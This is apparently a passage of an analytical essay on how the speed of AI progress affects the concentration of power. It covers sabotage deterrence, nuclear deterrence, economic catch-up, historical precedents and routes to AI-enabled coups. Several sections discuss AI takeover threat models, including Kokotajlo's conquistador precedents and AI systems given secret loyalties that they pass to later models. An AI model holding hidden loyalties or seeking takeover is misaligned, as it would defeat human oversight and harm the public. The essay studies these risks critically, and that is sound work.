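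### The cryptographic discoveries

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and did not publish the methods or name the algorithms. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

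The episode supports the worry that labs may know more than governments. The world's best-funded intelligence services learned of a flaw in cryptography now in use from two companies. But both companies did tell them, and officials could then warn operators of the most sensitive networks to switch to newer methods.

Competition may have made disclosure easier. If two labs can make the same kind of discovery separately, neither can count on keeping it secret for long. A lab a year ahead of everyone else would have more choice about whether to tell its government, sell the secret or use it. Washington could also decide which allies to brief before the public announcement, which favoured some states over others.

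### A claim about the last private company

In August 2026, Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, alongside governments. Baker himself would not bet on that outcome. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas called the story completely false, and the company's head of communications said Amodei had never made the remark. *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, covers the public exchange.

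In his own reply, Amodei discussed regulation and how AI companies talk about risk, but did not address the alleged remark. He rejected the idea that people must choose between concentrating AI in a few regulated companies and spreading it widely. In his view, AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because capability depends so heavily on scale. Downloadable models help only partly, since they shift power towards whoever has the most computers. He favours rules that restrain only the largest labs, such as California's SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

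The alleged remark is second-hand and firmly denied, so it is poor evidence of what Anthropic intends. Amodei's argument deserves more attention, though he has an interest in which rules governments adopt. If he is right, leaving the labs alone would not keep power dispersed. Baker, who is much more sceptical of regulation, said that a few months earlier he had seen nationalisation as the main risk to Anthropic.

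### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that controls its own labs still has to worry about other countries' labs. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state came close to AI dominance, its rivals would fear that it might use its AI against them or lose control of it, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since every state would expect this, none would try to dominate.

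Rivals could start quietly, by spying on an AI lab or corrupting a training run. They could then attack the lab's power supply through computer networks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can see what a project is doing, have time to act and can convince its owners that they would.

Satellites can spot a data centre being built. But in an intelligence explosion driven by software, better algorithms could make a lab far more capable with no change visible from above. To detect this, rivals would need spies or hackers inside the lab, or an agreement that allowed inspections.

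Governments would also need to interpret the evidence, agree on a response and prepare it. Three months of preparation would matter little if AI capability doubled every year, but if it doubled every month, the project might be able to defend itself by the time governments were ready to attack.

Making the threat believable is difficult at any takeoff speed. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and AI has no equivalent of a first nuclear test to mark the moment for action. In a slow takeoff, the leading country could advance in steps that were each too small to justify a war. In a fast one, it might gamble that its rivals would still be debating their response when it finished. Rivals who expected this gamble might attack early, on weak evidence.

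A successful attack would mainly cause delay. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a major American data centre typically takes 24 months from approval to operation, although OpenAI opened the first phase of one in Texas in 13 months. A state that lost such a site might need a year or two to replace it, but could still run copies of its model on any surviving chips. That delay would matter much more in a fast takeoff, so rivals would be most tempted to attack when they had the least time to be sure they should.

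Iran's military publicly threatened AI infrastructure, including OpenAI's Stargate data centre site in the United Arab Emirates, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But Iran was already at war with the United States, so the threat doesn't show that a state at peace would start a war to stop a training run.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A country that cannot match its rival's AI may still have nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that these weapons would limit what even a far stronger state could demand. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot coerce Russia over anything Russia considers vital.

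Deterrence depends on a "second-strike capability", the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. An attacker could try to remove it by destroying all the other side's weapons at once, cutting the links between leaders and their forces, or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever was left.

Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is vast and noisy, and submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. An attacker with an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines would have only a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten, and a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

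Missile launchers that move by road are easier to find. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. Defenders can respond by hiding launchers under netting, building fake ones and moving the real ones at night. Cyberattacks on command networks may be a more plausible way to prevent retaliation. But nobody can rehearse a cyberattack or a first strike on the real target, so a leader could never be certain that either would work.

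The crucial question for Winter-Levy is whether AI produces a military advantage faster than other states adapt. A software breakthrough could make missile launchers easier to find without the other side noticing. Filling an ocean with sensors or building a national missile defence would take longer and be visible. A sudden takeoff is therefore more likely to endanger land-based missiles and command networks than submarines. Even then, an army would have to test the new system, change its plans and rehearse thousands of steps.

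Nuclear deterrence will probably survive a slow takeoff, because states can keep adding decoys and safer communications. In a fast takeoff, the danger is greatest in the months when one side may have an advantage and the other cannot tell whether it does. Secure nuclear forces could also make sabotage less likely, because a country that trusted its submarines to survive an attack would have less reason to bomb a rival's data centres in those months.

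Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and these protect only a state's most vital interests. They would not stop a leader in AI from taking over export markets or setting the terms on which others could buy AI.

### Countries without a frontier lab

Most governments have neither a frontier lab nor many advanced chips. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025, and the European Union hosted less than 5 percent. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

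Speed is a problem as well as money. In June 2025 OpenAI's Texas site got its first chips, while the European Commission received 76 "expressions of interest" in its planned AI gigafactories. By December the Texas site was running about 100,000 chips, but the Commission had still not issued its formal call for proposals.

Time from approval to operation differs widely between the countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues studied:

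| Country | Typical time for a major data centre |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months |
| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

A typical project approved on the first day of a one-year takeoff would not be running by the end in any of these countries. Governments would have to rely on data centres already running or under construction during a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, faster permits and grid connections could change a country's position. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that building a year faster would move India from fifth to second among the ten countries they compared for returns on data centres. They also want democracies to pool their energy, capital and supply chains, which would take time to negotiate.

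Buying AI from abroad is quicker, but the supplier's government can cut it off. In June, foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of a US government order. A country that had replaced its tax officials with such a model would have had serious trouble collecting taxes.

### Whether poor countries can catch up

The industrial revolution made some countries much richer than others, a split that historians call the Great Divergence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, White House economists examine whether AI could cause a second one. They treat the future effects as uncertain and concentrate on present differences in investment, performance and adoption. Many of their measures double every few months. They also describe the administration's plan for American dominance in AI, partly through technology exports, so the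 government best placed to narrow the gap is also trying to stay ahead.

ChatGDP, a blog by a grant-maker who works on economic growth, has a model of how far poor countries might fall behind. Machines do a share *f* of all tasks and people do the rest, so output depends on capital and labour as follows:

*Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)*

As *f* rises, growth speeds up because it depends more on machines, which an economy can keep adding. In the central case, rich economies automate over 15 years and reach 18 percent annual growth, while poor countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, average incomes in poor countries are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay.

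The delay arises partly because low wages make automation unprofitable. In ChatGDP's example, a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. The robot's cost would have to fall 25-fold to match that of a worker in Lilongwe. That would take about 14 years if the cost halved every three years, or less than five if it halved every year.

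A faster takeoff could therefore shorten the delay if the price of machines is the main obstacle. Other obstacles, such as unreliable electricity, costly loans and a shortage of experienced managers, may ease much more slowly. If rich economies grow by 18 percent a year and poor ones by 3 percent until the poor ones catch up in adopting AI, a three-year delay makes the income ratio between them 1.5 times as large, and a ten-year delay almost four times as large.

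Past technologies give mixed evidence. According to research that ChatGDP cites, poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to. But the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objects that many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies, so they may not follow the rich countries' path at all. ChatGDP agrees that its assumption of a fixed delay is probably too optimistic.

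The forecast also depends on robots that can do most physical work. If AI takes over office work long before robots can build houses or assemble goods cheaply, countries with many young workers could specialise in physical work for export. Their governments would then have something rich economies needed, at least until robots improved.

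## What earlier technological transitions show

Writers who disagree about AI takeoff often appeal to the same episodes from history. Four of them differ enormously in speed and in how far ahead the leader was:

| Transition | How long it took | How long the lead lasted | Who gained inside the leading country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution, led by Britain | About a century | About a century | Industrialists early on, most workers after 1840 |
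| Electric power in factories, led by the United States | About four decades | Most of the twentieth century | Growing industries that were building new plants |
| Atomic bomb, built first by the United States | Under four years | Four years | The president |
| Conquest of Mexico and Peru by Spain | Two years for the Aztec capital, decades for the rest | About three centuries | The crown, once it had reined in the conquerors |

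### How far ahead Britain got

Britain gained its lead during a period of slow growth. Crafts (2020) calculates in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* that output per worker rose by a little less than 0.4 percent a year in the 60 years after 1770. At that rate, it takes more than 170 years to double. In a slow AI takeoff, as Christiano defines it, the whole world economy doubles in four years.

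Britain pulled ahead because most other countries were growing even more slowly. In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch published rough estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing:

| Year | Britain | United States | China and India together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2% | 0.1% | 57% |
| 1800 | 4% | 1% | 53% |
| 1860 | 20% | 7% | 28% |
| 1880 | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| 1913 | 14% | 32% | 5% |

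Even in 1880, Britain made less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. Its share of total output was smaller, at about 3 percent in 1700 and 9 percent in 1870, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison. The eightfold rise in Forethought's forecast for the United States matches Maddison's figures for Britain only if the count starts around 1500, long before steam power. If American output rose relative to everyone else's by as much as Britain's did between 1700 and 1870, the United States would go from a quarter of world output to about half, barely enough to produce more than the rest of the world combined.

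Parliament tried to protect Britain's lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had learned to run the new cotton-spinning machines as an apprentice, sailed to America in 1789 and had a mill working in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. By 1900 the United States was manufacturing more than Britain.

Britain's technology gave it far more power over some countries than over others. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, a small British force with steam-powered gunboats made China, an empire of about 400 million people, open its ports and give up Hong Kong. Britain could not have done this to France, which had most of the same weapons. Kokotajlo observes that the Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few advanced nations, which then kept one another in check. This did not protect countries outside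 that group, and several of the great powers later forced their own concessions from China.

### Did British workers share the gains?

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares the growth of wages, adjusted for prices, with the growth of output:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
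| 1780 to 1840 | Up 46% | Up 12% |
| 1840 to 1900 | Up 90% | Up 123% |

Allen estimates that profits rose from about 20 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent by the mid-nineteenth. Labour's share fell from about 60 percent to about 50 percent, then recovered by 1900.

Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. New techniques made workers more productive, but only if they had mills, machines and nearby housing. Employers short of capital could rarely hire more people instead. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at only about 0.2 in 1810. Because capital was scarce, its owners earned high returns, with the profit rate doubling from roughly 10 to 20 percent. Workers on average saved nothing, so investment had to come from profits and rents. By about 1850 investment had caught up with the new technology,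 and wages began to rise with output.

That recovery depended on machines needing workers. At an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.2, adding 10 percent more capital with the same workforce reduces the ratio of capital income to labour income by about a third. At an elasticity of 2, which AI might bring about, the same increase raises the ratio by about 5 percent, so labour's share would not recover.

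Historians also dispute whether the pause happened as Allen describes. Estimates of the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 vary widely:

| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

In Clark's figures, wages kept pace with output. Allen replies that Clark's price index is better than Feinstein's in some respects and worse in others, and that even Clark's figures show wages stalling for part of the period.

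Crafts makes a different criticism, keeping Allen's data on pay but pointing out that the prices of what workers buy and what they make can change differently. Suppose a spinner earns 10 shillings a week and spends it all on bread and rent. If those prices stay the same while the price of yarn halves, the spinner is no better off, but the mill owner has to sell twice as much yarn to pay the same wage. Workers can therefore receive a steady share of the value of what they make even though their living standards barely improve.

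Using the prices of what Britain produced, Crafts finds that labour's share of national income rose from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, while Allen finds that it fell to 44 percent. The share going to profits still grew, from 17 percent in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landowners' rents. Customers in other countries also got much of the benefit of British inventions. The amount of imports that Britain could buy with a given quantity of exports fell by 44 percent between 1801 and 1840, partly because competing mills kept cutting the price of cotton cloth.

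Nobody in this dispute thinks workers' lives improved quickly at first. In the earnings series Crafts uses, real wages were only about 12 percent higher in 1820 than in 1770. Crafts and Mills attribute the slow wage growth largely to a population surge, which had little to do with machines. The slow rise in living standards is therefore better established than the claim that industrialists took a growing share from workers.

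National averages also hide what happened to particular trades. Britain had about 250,000 cotton handloom weavers around 1820 and fewer than 50,000 by 1850. The transition was fast for them, even though the economy as a whole changed slowly.

### Why the elite gave workers the vote

After the first Reform Act in 1832, about 813,000 of roughly 24 million British people could vote. A second act in 1867 increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and a third doubled it in 1884. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) asks why a rich elite would share power with people who were likely to tax it.

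They argue that the elite feared a revolution. Farm workers rioted across southern England in 1830, and crowds rioted in London's Hyde Park in 1866. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the first Reform Act, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

Paying the poor to stay calm would have cost the elite less than giving them the vote, but the poor could not rely on the payments continuing. Suppose the vote would bring a poor household £10 a year through higher taxes on the rich, and a revolution would bring it £6 a year after accounting for the destruction. The elite offers £10 in any year when revolution threatens and nothing in other years. If the threat arises one year in five, the payments average only £2 a year, so the household does better by revolting unless it gets the vote. If the threat arises four years in five, the payments average £8 a year and the household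 accepts them.

A group that can threaten the elite only occasionally may win more lasting rights than one that always can. Acemoglu and Robinson use this idea to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century but did not become a real democracy until 1919.

They also argue that changing values do not explain the timing well, because ideas about equality had spread decades before most of the reforms. Competition between parties seems insufficient too, because the Conservatives lost the next election after passing the 1867 act, although they may have expected to win it. Changing values better explain votes for women, since the suffragettes never threatened a revolution.

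Income inequality in England and Wales fell after the reforms, from about 63 on the 0 to 100 Gini scale in 1871 to 44 in 1901. But *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, a later paper by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, finds that democracy can raise inequality as well as lower it.

The theory gives workers threatened by AI a reason to demand lasting rights, not just payments, while employers still need them. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted, and their own account of France contradicts this. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in 1851.

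The British reforms also took a long time. The first came more than 60 years after James Watt patented his improved steam engine, and women did not get the vote on equal terms until 1928. The poor could riot and strike throughout that period. In a takeoff lasting ten years, workers might lose that leverage before they had won anything with it.

### Electric motors and the spread of technology

Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

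A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts connected the shaft to the machines, so owners had to put the machines where the belts could reach, often on several floors. Many owners who electrified early just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

Electricity brought big gains to factories when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and repair one machine without stopping the others. Few wanted to scrap a working factory to do this, so the first to adopt the new design were fast-growing industries that needed new buildings anyway. The economist Paul David linked about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity during the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

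The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this kind of slow reorganisation also determines which countries become powerful. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and are useful in most industries. Ding thinks the country that gains most from such a technology is the one that uses it most widely, even if someone else invented it.

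Britain had many mechanics and engineers who could install and adapt machines, some of them trained at evening lectures. In the late nineteenth century, Germany made the most celebrated discoveries in chemistry, but machine tools and interchangeable parts spread across many American industries, and the United States became more productive. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics, while computers spread more widely through the American economy. Ding attributes the difference in each case largely to education that produced many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

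*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Daniel Drezner finds the history persuasive but objects that people recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Ding answers that researchers can find early signs in patents by counting how many fields mention a technology.

David Kang argues more simply that Japan failed to overtake the United States because it had far fewer people. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's income per person reached about 85 percent of the American level, and its total output 71 percent. These figures cannot be on the same scale, because Japan had only about half as many people, so 85 percent of American income per person would have made its economy a little over 40 percent as large. The 71 percent figure reflects a strong yen. Kang's objection therefore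 still has force, and it matters for China, which has four times the American population and could match American output with a quarter of the output per person.

Ding expected the United States to be better than China at spreading AI through its economy, and he criticised American officials for focusing on stopping inventions from leaking. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he still argued that adoption mattered more than invention.

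Ding's history is encouraging for countries without the best lab, at least in a slow takeoff, because they can train engineers and may have decades to overtake the inventor. A fast takeoff leaves no time for this, but it could also make the training less necessary. An AI that can redesign a factory and direct the builders supplies much of the engineering skill that countries used to need before they could use a new technology. Two of Ding's reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask whether AI is different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread.

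Ding's theory is also about which economy becomes most productive over decades. A country could lead on that measure and still lose a conflict to a rival that had a much better weapon for one year.

### When established firms lose

Adoption also changes which firms are strong. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied American cement makers, airlines and minicomputer makers in *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986). They found that the effect on firms depended on whether a breakthrough built on existing firms' knowledge or made it obsolete.

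When airlines adopted jet aircraft, their existing routes, pilots and mechanics became more valuable. In the 1890s, by contrast, experience with upright cement kilns was of little use in running the new rotary kilns, which burned powdered coal. Existing firms usually introduced the breakthroughs that built on existing knowledge, and their industries became more stable. New firms were more likely to introduce breakthroughs that made existing knowledge less useful, and it became harder to predict which firms would survive.

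AI could add to an established organization's skills or make them less valuable. Software that reads scans adds to what a hospital chain can already do. But a law firm that bills clients for junior lawyers' research sells work that AI could do instead, and its long experience of training those lawyers may lose most of its value.

Extra time does not always save a company in the law firm's position. A Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, but the company filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Its rival Fujifilm survived by using its knowledge of chemicals and coatings to make other products. A slow takeoff should therefore help hospital chains more than law firms, which would have to use the time to find something else to sell.

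### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The atomic bomb gave a much more sudden advantage than any factory technology. For four years only the United States had it, and a single bomb could destroy the centre of a city. The United States did not use this monopoly to dominate the world, partly because its government was reluctant to start a war and partly because it had far less usable force than the word "monopoly" suggests.

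The United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, according to figures the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982. Crews stored the 1948 bombs in pieces, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. Only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity. It concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and that the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

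Soviet leaders did not act as if they had to obey Washington. They backed a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 until May 1949. The United States broke the blockade by flying in food and coal.

The American stockpile grew to about 300 atomic bombs in 1950, when the Soviet Union had perhaps five. The United States could therefore have done far more damage just after losing its nuclear monopoly than at any time while it had one. Having enough bombs and aircraft mattered more than being first.

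An AI leader could copy a model in minutes, whereas making plutonium for another bomb took months. But the leader would still need enough chips to run all the copies.

Within the United States, the atomic bomb concentrated power in the presidency. In September 1948, a National Security Council policy paper left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president, although the constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The president could now start a nuclear war before Congress could meet. American officials accepted this because they thought there would be no time to consult anyone. During a fast takeoff, decisions about AI could shift to a president or a chief executive for the same reason.

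### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo examines cases in which a small group gained control over far larger populations. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, usually with no more than a few thousand men, and gave Portugal control over much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

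Kokotajlo concludes that a group can take over a region without overwhelming technology. Better weapons and ships helped Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, but so did their experience of similar campaigns and their skill at exploiting local politics. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could have comparable advantages well before it could defeat everyone in open war.

The usual objection is that the Spanish conquests owed much to disease. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the throne.

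Kokotajlo answers this with the example of Afonso, because people in India and Malaya had already lived with the diseases that Europeans carried. But Afonso's success was more limited. The Portuguese held ports and taxed ships but did not rule the Indian interior, and Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513.

Historians make a second objection about who did the fighting. Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the Spaniards depended heavily on local allies with their own reasons to fight. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities joined the final siege of the Aztec capital, far outnumbering the Spaniards. Restall also rejects the idea that the conquest was quick or complete. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

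The Spanish also had a large advantage in military technology over the Aztecs and Incas, who had no steel, guns or horses, and no recent knowledge of the people who did. By contrast, an AI lab's rivals would know roughly what it was building, and most would have slightly older versions of it.

Kokotajlo also chose three men who won. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with weapons similar to theirs, and only four of the roughly 300 men he led inland survived. Hernando de Soto brought more than 600 men to the same region in 1539. He died there, and about half of his men never came back. A fair test would list every expedition with such an advantage and count how many succeeded.

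These cases show that takeovers of this kind are possible and that a divided society is easier to take over, but they are weak evidence about how likely such a takeover is. We can learn more from them about a leader facing people who have never seen its technology than about one lab facing another.

### Which lessons still apply to AI

No earlier technology replaced workers in general. When looms took over weaving, people moved to other jobs that machines could not do. The closest case is the horse. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and lorries did nearly everything that farmers had used the animals for. Unlike horses, people can vote, own machines and revolt. The recovery of wages after 1840 would be a good guide to the effects of AI only while some essential tasks still require people.

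Earlier technologies improved themselves a little, though people had to design each improvement. Steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that fuelled them, and machine tools made better machine tools. According to Allen's figures, efficiency grew by 0.2 percent a year in the late eighteenth century and 0.9 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Growth accelerated so gradually that the Industrial Revolution is little evidence about whether AI research could speed itself up.

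Earlier transitions are also hard to compare with a fast AI takeoff because even the "fast" ones took decades, and some parts of life would not speed up with the technology. A child would still take almost two decades to grow up, and a weaver who lost his trade at 45 could not learn another any faster. These processes would take up a much larger part of a fast takeoff than they did of the Industrial Revolution, so we cannot simply speed up the whole history tenfold, with Engels' pause lasting six years and the three reform acts passing within about five.

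The slow electrification of factories is still useful for predicting how quickly AI will change existing businesses. It is less useful for new factories or data centres designed around AI, because the fastest adopters David describes had no old buildings to protect.

Two of the lessons about power depend less on these differences. Countries without advanced technology had little protection against those that had it, even when the advanced countries were rivals. This held during both Britain's century-long rise and Cortés's two-year campaign, so it probably does not depend much on speed. The nuclear monopoly suggests that a leader needs enough machines, and confidence that they will work, before it can force others to obey. Both lessons should apply to AI unless better software alone is enough to force others to obey.

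The Spanish crown later took back control from the conquerors, who had gone out as private adventurers with royal permission. This may be the part of the history that matters most for private AI labs. The crown sent a viceroy to govern Mexico in 1535. When Pizarro's brother Gonzalo led a revolt in Peru, it sent an envoy, Pedro de la Gasca, who had almost no troops when he arrived but could offer pardons. In 1548 most of Gonzalo's army deserted before the decisive battle, and Gasca had him executed. Offering pardons would not have worked against an army of machines that obeyed only its owner.

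## Which routes to concentrated power does each speed open?

Anyone who wants to take over a country today needs help from soldiers and officials, who might refuse. Gonzalo Pizarro lost Peru because his soldiers could desert. AI offers two ways around this problem. A small group could seize power suddenly, using AI to do the work that people might refuse to do, or it could build up money, contracts and influence over many years until nobody could challenge it. A fast takeoff suits the sudden route and a slow takeoff suits the gradual one, but either route is possible at either speed.

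### Coups that need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators fall if enough soldiers, officials and workers refuse to cooperate, and that AI able to do their work would remove this protection.

Recent events in South Korea show how much refusal can matter. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and they voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines trained to obey the president might well have kept the lawmakers out.

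Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three conditions that would make a coup easier. A head of state or company chief might command AI systems loyal to one person rather than to the law. Someone might give AI systems a secret loyalty that stayed hidden while the systems worked normally for an army or a ministry. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyber operations. 80,000 Hours adds that AI with a secret loyalty could pass it on to later models it helped train.

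Exclusive access is most likely in a fast takeoff, and it would favour the leaders of the best lab and the few officials who worked with them. But they would still face an army of people, because no army could replace most of its soldiers with machines in six months.

A slow takeoff makes a coup by a lab less likely, because no lab is likely to be far ahead of the others, but it does little to prevent one by a head of state. Armies would have years to automate, and the greatest danger might then come from a president who already had legal command of them.

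Secret loyalties in AI systems could be a problem at either speed. They are harder to find if the people hiding them have much better AI than the people looking for them, which is more likely when progress is fast. But whoever the AI is loyal to gains little power until governments and armies use it widely, and that takes time.

All of this reasoning concerns something that has never happened. 80,000 Hours points out that coups almost never occur in mature democracies, although every coup so far has needed many people. Generals also have a strong reason to reject weapons that obey a single politician, who could turn those weapons on them. Someone who did seize one government would still be far from ruling the world.

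### Entrenchment through markets and laws

The gradual route could start with market dominance. In the Apex AI story from 80,000 Hours, AI companies supply most of the American government's tax revenue by 2032. A government that gets most of its money from a few companies has a reason not to break them up. In the story, the president fails to stop a merger that would create a company with 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI.

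A dominant company can also influence the rules that apply to it. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when a regulator or legislature serves the industry it should be controlling. This can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on the companies for technical knowledge, hope to work for them later, or hear from their lobbyists more often than from anyone else.

In 2026, Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping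 its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model.

Independent evaluators would test the models, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who wanted another contract would still have a reason not to upset the lab. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

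The bill's list of risks also leaves out the use of AI to seize power. The list covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control of a model. If a lab's executives used an obedient, well-contained AI to take control of a government without any of these, the government apparently could not block that AI under the bill.

Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals the company had promoted openly since June. Companies often lobby for favourable rules, so a draft bill doesn't prove capture, and Congress has been moving away from capture. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal to override state AI laws for three years. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December, none of the three main bills on frontier AI would have overridden stronger state laws.

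Political spending may become more important as the labs grow. In August 2025, a group of technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants stronger rules. As long as the companies disagree, their spending partly cancels out. But one percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, at the rate it reached in 2026, would be $470 million, more than four times what Leading the Future started with.

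Winning elections and writing laws take years, so gaining power this way seems to require either a slow takeoff or action before a fast one. A company that obtained weak rules before a fast takeoff would keep them throughout it, because no legislature could change them in time.

### How long checks take

The table compares the time that some checks need with the number of times AI capability would double while people waited for them.

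| Check | Time needed | Doublings at one a year | Doublings at one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of an American merger review | 1 month | 0.1 | 1 |
| Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic | 6 months | 0.5 | 6 |
| Start of most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act, once it is law | 18 months | 1.5 | 18 |
| Interval between elections to the House of Representatives | 2 years | 2 | 24 |
| Interval between presidential elections | 4 years | 4 | 48 |
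| Antitrust case over Google's search engine, from filing to remedies | 4 years 10 months | 4.8 | 58 |
| European AI Act, from proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months | 5.3 | 63 |

Over 18 months, capability that doubles every year grows to 2.8 times its starting level, while capability that doubles every month grows about 260,000-fold. Nobody knows what growth that large would mean in practice, and progress might well slow down before then. But a one-year takeoff would end before any check in the last five rows was complete, unless someone had started the check beforehand or an election happened to fall within that year.

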